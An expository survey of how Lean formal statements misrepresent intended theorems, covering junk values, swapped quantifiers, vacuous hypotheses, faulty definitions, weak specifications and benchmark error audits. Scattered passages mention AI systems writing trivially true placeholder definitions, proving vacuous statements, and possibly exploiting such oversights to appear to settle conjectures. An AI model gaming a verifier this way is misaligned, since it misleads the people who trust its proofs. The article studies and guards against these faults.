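As s approaches 1, the right side approaches Λ₀(1) − 1, which is the value in question. On the left, ζ(s) is 1/(s − 1) + γ plus an error that tends to 0, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The factor g(s) is 1 + ½(γ + log 4π)(s − 1) plus smaller terms. The two copies of 1/(s − 1) cancel, leaving γ − ½(γ + log 4π) = ½(γ − log 4π), which is about −0.98.

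The original statement was safe, but only by luck, and Loeffler and Stoll had to add a theorem about ζ near 1 to Mathlib to establish this. They called the episode "somewhat embarrassing", and warned that an AI system might one day exploit such an oversight and lead mathematicians to believe that it had settled a conjecture. Buzzard confirmed in Boldt's thread that Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis now assumes s ≠ 1, although it does not strictly need to. Mathlib's documentation page *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1 or s → 0* still lists the theorem that ζ(1) is not 0, and attributes it to "Mathlib's particular conventions".

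The junk value came from a division several steps below the definition of ζ, and the definition itself contains no visible warning such as "if s = 1 then 0". Looking up the convention for ζ would therefore not have helped until somebody did this calculation.

### Distances and undeclared names

Other misunderstandings involve no junk value at all. The natural way to write a point in the plane is as a pair of real numbers, with the type `Fin 2 → ℝ`. According to Mathlib's *Product of pseudometric spaces*, the distance on such a type is the "sup distance", which is the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. The distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is therefore 4, not 5:

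```
example : dist (![0, 0] : Fin 2 → ℝ) ![3, 4] = 4
```

With the distance on `Fin 2 → ℝ`, a circle is a square. The claim that no four points in the plane are all at distance 1 from one another is true in ordinary geometry, where the maximum is three points, which form an equilateral triangle. It is false for `Fin 2 → ℝ`, because the corners of a unit square are a counterexample. Ordinary distance requires the type `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`.

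The choice of distance matters when a theorem mentions actual lengths or shapes. Changing the distance then usually turns the theorem into a statement about something else, which may be true or false, and easier or harder to prove. The choice doesn't affect theorems about limits or continuity, because each of the two distances is at most a constant multiple of the other.

An author can also introduce an unwanted distance by adding `[MetricSpace ℝ]` to the hypotheses as a precaution. This gives the real numbers a second, arbitrary distance, though it looks like a reminder that they already have one. Voss constructed an example where Lean displays the goal `dist 0 1 = dist 0 1` but cannot prove it, because one side uses the ordinary distance and the other uses the new one.

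Lean can add parameters without the author writing any. Lean's *Additional Conveniences*, part of a guide to programming in Lean, describes a feature that turns undeclared names into parameters of a definition when Lean can work out their types. This saves programmers from declaring a type variable each time they write a function on lists. It also turns typing errors into mathematics. Here the author meant to assume that n is prime, but typed p:

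```
theorem odd_of_prime (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime p) (h2 : 2 < n) : Odd n := by
  sorry
```

With `autoImplicit` on, Lean reads this as a claim about every n above 2 and every prime p. The claim is false for n = 4 and p = 3, but the statement compiles. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider this especially risky when language models write the statements, since the mistake may stay hidden until someone tries to prove the theorem and finds it trivial or impossible. They recommend `set_option autoImplicit false`, which makes Lean reject the undeclared name immediately.

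### Cardinality and dimension

Mathlib's function `Nat.card` returns the number of elements of a type as a natural number. For an infinite type, it returns 0:

```
example : Nat.card ℕ = 0 := by simp
```

In Lean, the size of an infinite group is 0. Thomas Browning argued in Srinivas's thread that this is "the perfect junk value" for most of group theory, where theorems about size involve only multiplication and divisibility. Lagrange's theorem, for example, is that the size of a subgroup divides the size of the whole group. Every number divides 0, so the theorem is true in Lean even without the assumption that the group is finite.

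`Nat.card` is 0 for infinite types, so an upper bound on it does not exclude them. For example, every group with fewer than six elements is commutative, but the hypothesis `Nat.card G < 6` also admits every infinite group. The invertible 2 × 2 real matrices form an infinite group that is not commutative, so the formal statement is false.

The dimension of a vector space works the same way. Mathlib has two functions for it. `Module.rank` returns a cardinal number, which can be infinite. `Module.finrank` converts that cardinal to a natural number, and Mathlib's *Finite dimension of vector spaces* states the convention that it returns 0 when the dimension is infinite.

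This convention weakened the lemma by Clason and colleagues. The lemma is that if U and V are subspaces, U is finite-dimensional, and dim U < dim V, then V contains a nonzero vector orthogonal to U. To prove this, consider the orthogonal projection onto U as a linear map from V to U. The map cannot be injective because dim U < dim V, so it sends some nonzero v in V to 0. This v is orthogonal to U because its projection onto U is 0.

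The argument also works when V is infinite-dimensional, since no linear map from an infinite-dimensional space to a finite-dimensional one is injective. For example, in the space of square-summable sequences, let U be the line through (1, 0, 0, …) and V the whole space. Then (0, 1, 0, …) is a nonzero vector in V orthogonal to U.

With real scalars and a few technical details left out, the AI agents' first version looked like this:

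```
theorem dimension_counting {U V : Submodule ℝ X} [FiniteDimensional ℝ U]
    (h : Module.finrank ℝ U < Module.finrank ℝ V) :
    ∃ v ∈ V, v ≠ 0 ∧ v ∈ Uᗮ := by
  sorry
```

For the line U and the whole space V, the informal hypothesis 1 < ∞ is true, but the formal hypothesis `h` is 1 < 0, which is false. The formal lemma therefore never applies when V is infinite-dimensional, although the informal one is arguably most obvious in that case.

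The repaired version uses `Module.rank` instead of `Module.finrank`, so it compares the dimensions as cardinals. In the example, the hypothesis is again that 1 is less than an infinite cardinal.

Very little about the first version looks suspicious. Its hypotheses are satisfiable, so it is not vacuous. Each formal hypothesis also has a counterpart in the informal lemma, so a reader comparing the two clause by clause would find no mismatch. Clason and colleagues conclude that a reviewer must know the junk value of every function in a statement to read it correctly.

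### Junk in a hypothesis and junk in a conclusion

The group example and the dimension lemma both have the junk value 0 in a strict inequality among their hypotheses. The group statement became false because 0 satisfies its inequality, whereas the dimension lemma became weaker because 0 violates its inequality.

For a theorem of the form "if H(x), then C(x)", there are four possibilities at an x where a function returns junk:

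| Where the junk value sits | It makes that part true | It makes that part false |
|---|---|---|
| In the hypothesis | The theorem now covers x as well, and is false if C(x) fails. Example: groups with fewer than six elements | The theorem no longer covers x. Example: the dimension lemma |
| In the conclusion | The theorem holds at x, but for the wrong reason. Example: an upper bound on a divergent integral | The theorem is false if H(x) holds. Example: (a/b)·b = a when b = 0 |

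A false theorem can't be proved, so the other two outcomes are the dangerous ones. A junk value can make a hypothesis false, so that the proof doesn't have to cover that case, or make the conclusion true, so that proving it takes almost no effort.

A formal statement can exclude a case without harm if the informal theorem never covered it. The original formal version of the Riemann hypothesis included the hypothesis ζ(s) = 0. The junk value at s = 1 turned out to be −0.98, so the hypothesis was false there and the formal statement excluded that point, as the informal one does. In the dimension lemma, however, the excluded case was part of the informal claim.

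A junk value in a conclusion can be just as misleading. Suppose a paper proves that an equation has at most five solutions, and someone formalizes this as `Nat.card S ≤ 5`, where S is the set of solutions. The formal theorem would also be true if S were infinite, because `Nat.card` of an infinite set is defined to be 0. Someone could therefore prove the theorem by showing that S is infinite, which contradicts the paper's claim.

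For conclusions, the usual remedy is to assert that a value exists as well as what it is. In Mathlib, `HasSum f a` means that the series f converges and its sum is a, and `HasDerivAt` is similar for derivatives. Loeffler and Stoll defined their own version for the series they needed. The bound on the number of solutions can use `Set.encard`, which counts the elements of a set and returns infinity if the set is infinite, so `Set.encard S ≤ 5` is false if S is infinite.

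## Vacuous, weakened and altered statements

A translator who knows every junk value in Mathlib can still misstate a theorem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large collection of research problems stated in Lean and classifies by cause the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed in the collection. Plain mistranslations, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis, are the largest group at 48%. Misunderstandings of Lean's types and operations, such as truncated subtraction, account for 35%.

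### Quantifiers in the wrong order

The extreme value theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh compare three Lean versions of it. This one is faithful:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
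  sorry
```

Here H is "K is compact and nonempty, and f is continuous on K", and C is "there is a point x in K such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K".

The second version leaves out `hne`, the hypothesis that K is nonempty. H′ is therefore weaker than H, which makes the statement stronger and, in this case, false. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point x. The English sentence also leaves out nonemptiness, so a word-for-word translation produces this false version.

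The third version keeps all the hypotheses but swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x may depend on y, so one can take x = y. The proof, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩`, uses none of the hypotheses. The conclusion even holds for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum.

A successful proof does not show whether a statement is the faithful version or the swapped one, because both are provable. C implies C′, since a maximum point x works for every y, so any proof of the faithful theorem becomes a proof of the swapped one with one extra step. The unused hypotheses are a clue, but not a reliable one, because a prover might find the maximum first and use every hypothesis to prove a trivial statement.

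A failed proof attempt is more informative. Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately altered Mathlib statements and flagged those their prover could not prove within a time limit. This method caught 62% of the statements with altered hypotheses but only 46% of those with altered quantifiers.

A declaration outside the theorem's text can also introduce the wrong quantifier. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs exactly k colors and has certain other properties. In Lean, a graph needs a type V of vertices. The version in *Formal Conjectures* declared V earlier in the file, and Lean turns such a declaration into "for every V" at the front of the theorem. The formal statement therefore required a suitable graph on every V, including one with a single vertex, where one color is always enough.

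A misplaced parenthesis had a similar effect on Erdős Problem 1054, which asks whether a certain ratio f(n)/n has an infinite limit superior, meaning that it takes arbitrarily large values. The two versions were:

```
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)    -- wrong
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤    -- right
```

The wrong version takes the limit superior of the *claim* "f(n)/n is infinite". Lean accepts this because Mathlib's `limsup` also works on true-or-false values, where it means "true infinitely often". The statement therefore means "f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n", which is false because every f(n)/n is finite.

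### Conditions left out

Dropping a condition from the hypotheses makes a theorem stronger, and often false. Four examples come from Mohammad and Sheikh, *Formal Conjectures*, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues:

| Intended claim | Missing condition | Counterexample without it |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous | The interval is closed | 1/x between 0 and 1 |
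| 997 distinct points in the plane have at least 1,991 midpoints | The points are distinct | All the points coincide |
| If A and B are subsets of {1, …, N} with at least N^0.49 elements each, some a + b is composite | N is large enough | N = 1 and A = B = {1}, since 1 + 1 is prime |
| A group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective | Every element has an inverse | (a, b) ↦ a + b on pairs of natural numbers |

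In the last example, an AI system wrote "monoid" instead of "group". A monoid is like a group, but its elements need not have inverses. This change makes the theorem false. The usual proof turns f(x) = f(y) into f(xy⁻¹) = 1, which requires y to have an inverse. The map in the table is a counterexample, since it sends only (0, 0) to 0, so its kernel is trivial, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh's main tests, which rely on provability, missed the change, but a separate check of the statement's structure flagged it. They nevertheless class it as "convention drift", a difference of notation that tests of provability cannot detect, because the statement uses no group axioms beyond those of a monoid.

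The second fault in the formal version of the midpoint problem was that it paired each point with itself, so every point counted as its own midpoint. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, there are 1,991 midpoints between different points, but 1,993 under the formal definition. Adding only the missing hypothesis would have produced a true theorem slightly weaker than the contest problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a corrected version that fixes both faults.

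Dropping a condition from the conclusion weakens a statement. In one textbook exercise, the reader must show that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime factor p of 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose order is a power of p.) The Lean version requires only that p be a natural number. When p = 1, the Sylow subgroup contains only the identity and is therefore normal, so the exercise becomes trivial.

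Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier. This is true of omissions from the conclusion, as in the Sylow exercise, but omitting a hypothesis leaves the prover with fewer assumptions to use.

### Hypotheses that cannot all hold

The term "vacuity" comes from hardware and software verification. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces it to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 on specifications that pass a check for the wrong reason. For example, "every request gets an answer" is true of a system that never receives a request. Kupferman and Vardi later broadened the definition to include any specification with a part that makes no difference to the outcome. The swapped extreme value theorem would count as vacuous in that sense, because its hypotheses make no difference, but not in the narrower sense used here, because many sets and functions satisfy them.

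A theorem can be vacuous even when each hypothesis looks right. *CombiBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues analyse an early version of one of them. In this problem, a word W made of the letters a and b repeats forever in both directions, and its minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if aU, bU, Ua and Ub all appear in W. The problem is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

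A number c is a period of W if W(z + c) = W(z) at every position z. Mathlib's `Function.Periodic W c` means exactly this. To express that N is the minimal period, the formal statement assumed that N is a period and that no smaller number is:

```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

This sounds like the definition of "minimal", but N′ can be 0. Moving along the word by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 is a period of every word. The contradiction then takes three steps:

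1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so N is greater than 0.
2. Applying `hW'` to N′ = 0 gives "0 is not a period of W".
3. But W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z, so 0 is a period of W.

The word …aabaabaab… has minimal period 3. For n = 1 it satisfies H, because 3 is greater than 2, but it does not satisfy H′, which requires that none of 0, 1 and 2 be a period. Since 0 is a period of every word, no word satisfies H′, and the theorem would be provable with any conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives the contradiction without using the part about ubiquitous words.

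The fix is to also require 0 < N′. The number 0 satisfies the definition of a period, so no junk value is involved. Mathematicians just exclude 0 when they talk about the smallest period.

Another contradiction in their examples comes from a notational convention. An inequality about numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ also uses aₙ₊₁, which the problem defines as another name for a₁. The Lean version requires the whole list, including aₙ₊₁, to be strictly increasing. This would make aₙ₊₁ both greater than a₁ and equal to it, which is impossible for any n ≥ 1.

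Sometimes nobody has shown whether a theorem's hypotheses can hold. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project that builds the elementary functions from a single operation. Some of its corollaries depend on a *typeclass*, a package of structure and assumptions that Lean normally fills in automatically. The project provides no example that satisfies this typeclass, so the corollaries may be vacuous. It labels them as conditional, much as mathematicians label theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Without the label, a reader could mistake the typeclass for routine background.

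### Dropped content

A problem may ask for two things when its formal version asks for only one. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad gives the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

The problem also asks when equality occurs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that several versions of miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, state only the inequality. In these versions H′ is the same as H, but C′ is only half of C. A later version adds that the expression is 0 exactly when a = b = c.

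Problems that ask for a value are difficult to state even when the translator omits nothing. For a question such as "what is the smallest n with property P?", *Formal Conjectures* leaves one gap for the answer and another for the proof. A solver could fill the first gap with `sInf {n | P n}`, Lean's notation for "the smallest n with property P". This answer is correct if any such n exists, but it only restates the question. Lean cannot check whether an answer is informative, so a person has to.

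Dropped content matters just as much when the theorem is about a program. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a Lean course, defines a correct sorting function in two parts. Slightly shortened, the definition is:

```
def CorrectSort (sort : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

A sorting function must, for every list `xs`, return a rearrangement of `xs` in increasing order. If the specification required only increasing order, a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. A function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy a specification that required only a rearrangement.

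*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification "weak" if it accepts two programs that disagree on some input. "The output is in order" is weak because it accepts both a sorting program and a program that always returns the empty list. A strong specification can still be wrong, such as one that determines the output completely but requires decreasing order instead of increasing order. Some weak specifications are fine, such as one that asks for any shortest route between two places.

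A missing half of a specification can be hard to notice. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes a program that reports whether an array is sorted. Its original specification had two conditions: if the array is in order, the program answers "sorted", and if the program answers "not sorted", some pair is out of order. Although they mention different answers, the conditions are equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other. A program that always answers "sorted" satisfies both. The corrected specification requires the answer "sorted" exactly when the array is in order.

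In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) used small test cases to check a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified, and found notable gaps in the specifications of 8 of the 52 algorithms. The specification for inserting an item into a hash table allowed the insertion to fail every time, even when there was room. Prim's algorithm is supposed to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, but its specification covered the sizes of some arrays and a few boundary values, and did not require the edges to connect anything. Swamy and Lahiri caution that tests this small may have missed other gaps.

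### Definitions behind the theorem

A theorem can look correct and still be wrong because of a definition it uses. When rzeta0 (2024), in *definitions are not proved*, asked other Lean users how definitions can go wrong, Daniel Weber gave an extreme example:

```
def GoldbachConjecture : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2

theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture := rfl
```

Lean attaches no meaning to the name `GoldbachConjecture`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives a similar warning about statements named `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It adds that an author can redefine the natural numbers or their basic operations, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is about something else.

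Honest mistakes are harder to spot. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients like this:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

No polynomial satisfies this definition, because every coefficient beyond a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even. For example, x + 1 has coefficients 1 and 1, but its coefficient of x² is 0. The theorem is vacuous if having this property is a condition in H′, and false if the existence of such a polynomial is part of C′. The repaired definition applies only to coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

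Another definition in the collection was too narrow. A group has polynomial growth if, for some finite set of generators, the number of elements that are products of at most n generators is bounded by C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The formal definition required this bound for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the only such element is the identity, so the count is 1. If d is at least 1, the bound is C·0ᵈ = 0, and the condition fails. So d must be 0, which makes the bound C for every n, and only finite groups can satisfy that.

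This would ruin Gromov's theorem, the result that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, meaning that it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. The hard direction, from polynomial growth to virtual nilpotence, would become trivial because it would cover only finite groups. The other direction would become false, with the integers as a counterexample.

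A definition can also be too broad. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into two or more non-overlapping cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The formal version used an existing definition of partition for subgroups, which requires the parts to generate the group but not to cover it. In the integers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} qualify, although they overlap at 0 and miss 1 and 5. The definition also excluded every genuine solution, because it required all the parts to be subgroups, and any two subgroups overlap at the identity.

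The simplest faulty definition is `True`, which holds of everything:

```
def IsSortedVersionOf (ys xs : List ℕ) : Prop := True

theorem sort_correct (xs : List ℕ) :
    IsSortedVersionOf (mySort xs) xs := trivial
```

The theorem reads like a proof that `mySort` works, but it would hold for any function from lists to lists. AI systems sometimes write placeholders of this kind. A conclusion of `True` can be legitimate if the author is open about it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a theorem about a sorting routine in which the condition on the output is `True`. The theorem's name ends in "totality", and it proves only that the routine returns a result for inputs of limited length.

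In some fields, most of what a reader has to check is definitions. Mathlib covers little combinatorics, so *CombiBench* had to define many concepts itself. More than a quarter of its formal statements are over 20 lines long, and the longest is 67 lines.

Weber advised proving that a new definition has the properties it should have. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition at once. Catching a definition that is too broad requires testing it on something it should exclude. If someone deletes `1 < p` from the definition of a prime, they can still prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime, and the mistake shows up only when they try to prove that 1 is not.

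## How often benchmark statements are wrong

Such faults are easiest to count in benchmarks. A prover benchmark is a fixed set of formal statements, usually paired with the English problems, and a prover's score is the share of statements it proves. Several groups have checked the best-known benchmarks for faults. Their estimates for miniF2F range from about 1% of statements to more than half, depending on what each group counts as a fault and how it looks for one.

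### Warnings and certified faults

Ammanamanchi and colleagues made the widest search, running automatic checkers over five benchmarks. Besides miniF2F and *CombiBench*, they covered ProofNet (371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks), ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials) and FormalMATH (5,560 problems, from school olympiads to undergraduate courses). The checkers flag expressions that may return junk values, and they also try to refute each statement or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. They produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems, and 398 of those findings count as mechanically certified, for example by a counterexample.

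| Finding | All variants | Full FormalMATH alone |
|---|---|---|
| Division with no guard against 0 | 1,518 | 1,127 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at 0 | 796 | 582 |
| Root, logarithm or inverse that may be undefined | 540 | 351 |
| Integer division that rounds | 538 | 423 |
| Unproved axiom in the problem file | 199 | 0 |
| Counterexample | 79 | 55 |

The table leaves out some smaller categories, such as variables that a statement declares and never uses.

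Dividing 4,833 by 10,318, which gives nearly half, does not measure the share of benchmark statements that are wrong, because both totals include repeated problems. Developers have copied, ported and repackaged these benchmarks, and the audit covers 13 variants, seven of them versions of miniF2F. Two of the seven contain the same statements, split differently into training and test sets, so the audit counts their 74 findings twice. The five original benchmarks have only 6,844 problems between them.

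Many warnings are also false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 of them real. In the other 13, the statement had a guard in a form that the checker missed. Even a real warning may be harmless, since a missing guard at the front of a theorem often just makes the theorem more general. The number of warnings also does not fall as a benchmark improves. An early Lean 4 port of miniF2F has 79 warnings, while the two versions that human reviewers later corrected have 181 and 193.

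Some unguarded subtractions do real damage. One FormalMATH problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and claims that M is strictly contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
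| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains these numbers and 1. In Lean, N is missing 1 and 2, so it is a strict subset of M and the formal claim is false.

The 398 certified issues are more reliable than the warnings, but half of them, the 199 axioms, all in ProverBench, are not mistranslations. An axiom in a problem file is a fact that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving it. The fact may well be true. The audit's example is that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, which holds because the right side equals −1 + 1/(1 + a). A file with such an axiom is a poor test, but its theorem may still be a faithful translation.

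That leaves 199 certified issues, or about 2% of the 10,318 entries. This figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because a checker that reads only the formal statement cannot detect, for example, that the statement omits half of the English problem.

### When a missing hypothesis does no harm

Human readers can notice omissions, but they can also misjudge them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues did so with the linear algebra exercise mentioned earlier, whose formal version does not require V to be finite-dimensional. The exercise comes from a textbook by Sheldon Axler, by way of ProofNet. For a linear map T from V to W, it asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and satisfies range T = {Tu : u ∈ U}. In current Lean, the formal version would be:

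```
theorem exercise_3_8 {F V W : Type*} [Field F] [AddCommGroup V]
    [AddCommGroup W] [Module F V] [Module F W] (T : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker T = ⊥ ∧
      LinearMap.range T = LinearMap.range (T.domRestrict U) := by
  sorry
```

A short proof covers every V, finite-dimensional or not:

1. Choose a basis of the null space and extend it to a basis of V. If V is infinite-dimensional, this step uses the axiom of choice.
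2. Let U be the span of the added basis vectors. Then U meets the null space only in 0, and every v in V has the form u + k, with u in U and k in the null space.
3. Therefore Tv = Tu + Tk = Tu, so T already takes all its values on U.

Some infinite-dimensional cases do not need the axiom of choice. If V is the space of real polynomials and T is differentiation, the null space consists of the constants, and U can be the polynomials with constant term 0.

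A FormalMATH problem shows what a harmful omission looks like. It concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … such that, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version leaves out "positive":

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

The audit notes that n can now be 0. This makes the whole theorem vacuous rather than just adding a case. Mathlib's set of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis `ha` requires an empty sum to equal 2⁰, which means 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it.

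Both translators dropped a condition. A theorem about all vector spaces still covers the finite-dimensional ones, so proving the formal version of Axler's exercise also proves the original. The divisor theorem covers no sequences, so proving it would establish nothing about the original problem. An omission is a harmless generalization if the formal theorem is still true and still implies the intended one. A reviewer who counts every missing hypothesis as a fault will overstate the error rate.

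### What human reviewers count as wrong

In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) went through ProofNet by hand and found mistakes in 118 of its 371 statements, or 31.8%. ProofNet was written for Lean 3, and the Lean 4 versions in circulation were direct translations that kept the old mistakes. Poiroux and colleagues released a corrected set named ProofNet#. They were studying AI translation into formal statements, which researchers often score by testing whether a new statement is equivalent to the benchmark's own. If the benchmark's statement is wrong, a correct translation can be marked wrong.

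Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, reviewed all 488 problems of miniF2F. They imagined an AI system at a mathematical olympiad that had to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove it, earning credit only if the theorem matched the original problem. By this standard, the English and formal statements disagreed in more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 formal statements. They classed 16 of the old statements as unprovable, 88 as simplified and 81 as "excessively simplified".

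The 16 unprovable statements are clear faults. One says that if the cube root of r plus its reciprocal equals 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version writes the cube root as r to the power 1/3. For negative r, Mathlib's formula for real powers includes a factor of cos(π/3), so the result is half the cube root of |r|. When r = −(3 + √5)³, this gives (3 + √5)/2, whose reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2. The two add up to 3, so the hypothesis holds, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

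The simplified statements are more debatable. A 1990 contest problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The old Lean version assumed that none of the three denominators is 0. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the contest text does not state them and they make the proof easier, but anyone who reads the equation on paper takes them for granted. Removing them is safe here only because the junk values happen to add no solutions. If one denominator is 0, Lean evaluates the left side as −1/80, 7/48 or 1/15, depending on which one. In a different equation, the same edit could have made the theorem false.

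Another problem is to find the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The old version named the coordinates of the two points and applied the distance formula. The reviewers classed this as excessively simplified and rewrote it with sets of points in the Euclidean plane. The new version is harder to prove, but a mathematician would probably say both make the same claim. The "more than half" figure therefore includes statements that made the problem easier as well as statements that changed its meaning.

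*ReForm* (2025), which introduces an AI translation system, reports a lower figure for miniF2F from a separate check. Expert annotators found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's formal statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's.

| Benchmark | Reviewer | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Certified issues | 5 in 371 statements |
| ProofNet | Poiroux and colleagues | Formalization mistakes | 31.8% |
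| ProofNet | *ReForm* | Errors of meaning | 38.5% |
| miniF2F, current Lean 4 port | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Certified issues | 6 in 488 statements |
| miniF2F | *ReForm* | Errors of meaning | 16.4% |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Any mismatch with the problem, including simplification | More than half |

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, tested how much the criterion matters by applying a stricter rule to 150 statements that the *ReForm* annotators had passed. Under this rule, a formal statement must restate the text, apart from conversions that a reader can see at a glance. Only 94 statements met it. Another 36 were equivalent to the text, but showing this required an argument, and 12 relied on a reading or an assumption that the text does not state. The remaining 8 were not equivalent to the text at all.

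The experts had approved at least one vacuous theorem. The ProofNet exercise concerns two permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and whose product στ is the identity e. The formal version requires exactly one of them to move each element. But στ = e makes τ the inverse of σ, and a permutation moves the same elements as its inverse, so no permutations of a nonempty set satisfy both conditions.

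An exercise on square roots of normal operators also fails under the strict rule, because its Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The textbook assumes this throughout, but the exercise does not state it. The experts' verdict seems more sensible if the aim is to capture what the textbook's author meant. For a reader who has only the exercise, the strict verdict is right, because the formal theorem covers fewer spaces than the exercise does.

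### What repairs do to the scores

Ospanov and colleagues also ran the imagined olympiad. An AI translator had up to 128 attempts to turn each English problem into a statement that compiled, and a prover then had 32 attempts to prove it. Human experts compared the result with the original problem. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for translation and 69% for proving. If the two stages failed independently, together they should have solved about 67% of the problems, but the paper's abstract gives the best score as about 36%.

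Part of the gap came from the 97%, which was a language model's verdict. Human experts accepted only about 66% of the same system's translations. Much of the rest came from the benchmark, as the paper's full results for the test set show. (They include a better pair of systems than the abstract's 36% suggests.) The table gives that pair's scores with and without credit for proofs of excessively simplified theorems:

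| Version of the test set | With credit | Without credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, with answers supplied | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, as in the competition | 65.6% | 61.5% |

The corrections make many problems harder, which lowers the figures in the first column. They raise the figures in the second column because the English texts now state the problems properly, so a good translation of them earns credit.

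Provers that start from the benchmark's own formal statements lose on balance. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 73.4% on the original test set to 68.1% on the corrected version with answers supplied. Converted into problems solved, that is:

| Group of problems | Size | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
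| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

Faults had kept this prover from solving 5 problems and let it solve 17 others, so the overall change of 13 understates how many results they affected. Another prover, Goedel-V2, solved 19 fewer problems after the repairs, but the three faulty groups account for a net loss of only 2.

To isolate the first of these effects, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with certified faults and repaired them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the repairs, one solved 3 and the other 2. The sample is too small to tell how much a whole benchmark would change, but the result confirms that unprovable statements can hide some of a prover's ability. They also report the opposite effect in ProofNet, without giving figures. The provers they tested had lower pass rates on the statements that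 Poiroux and colleagues had strengthened.

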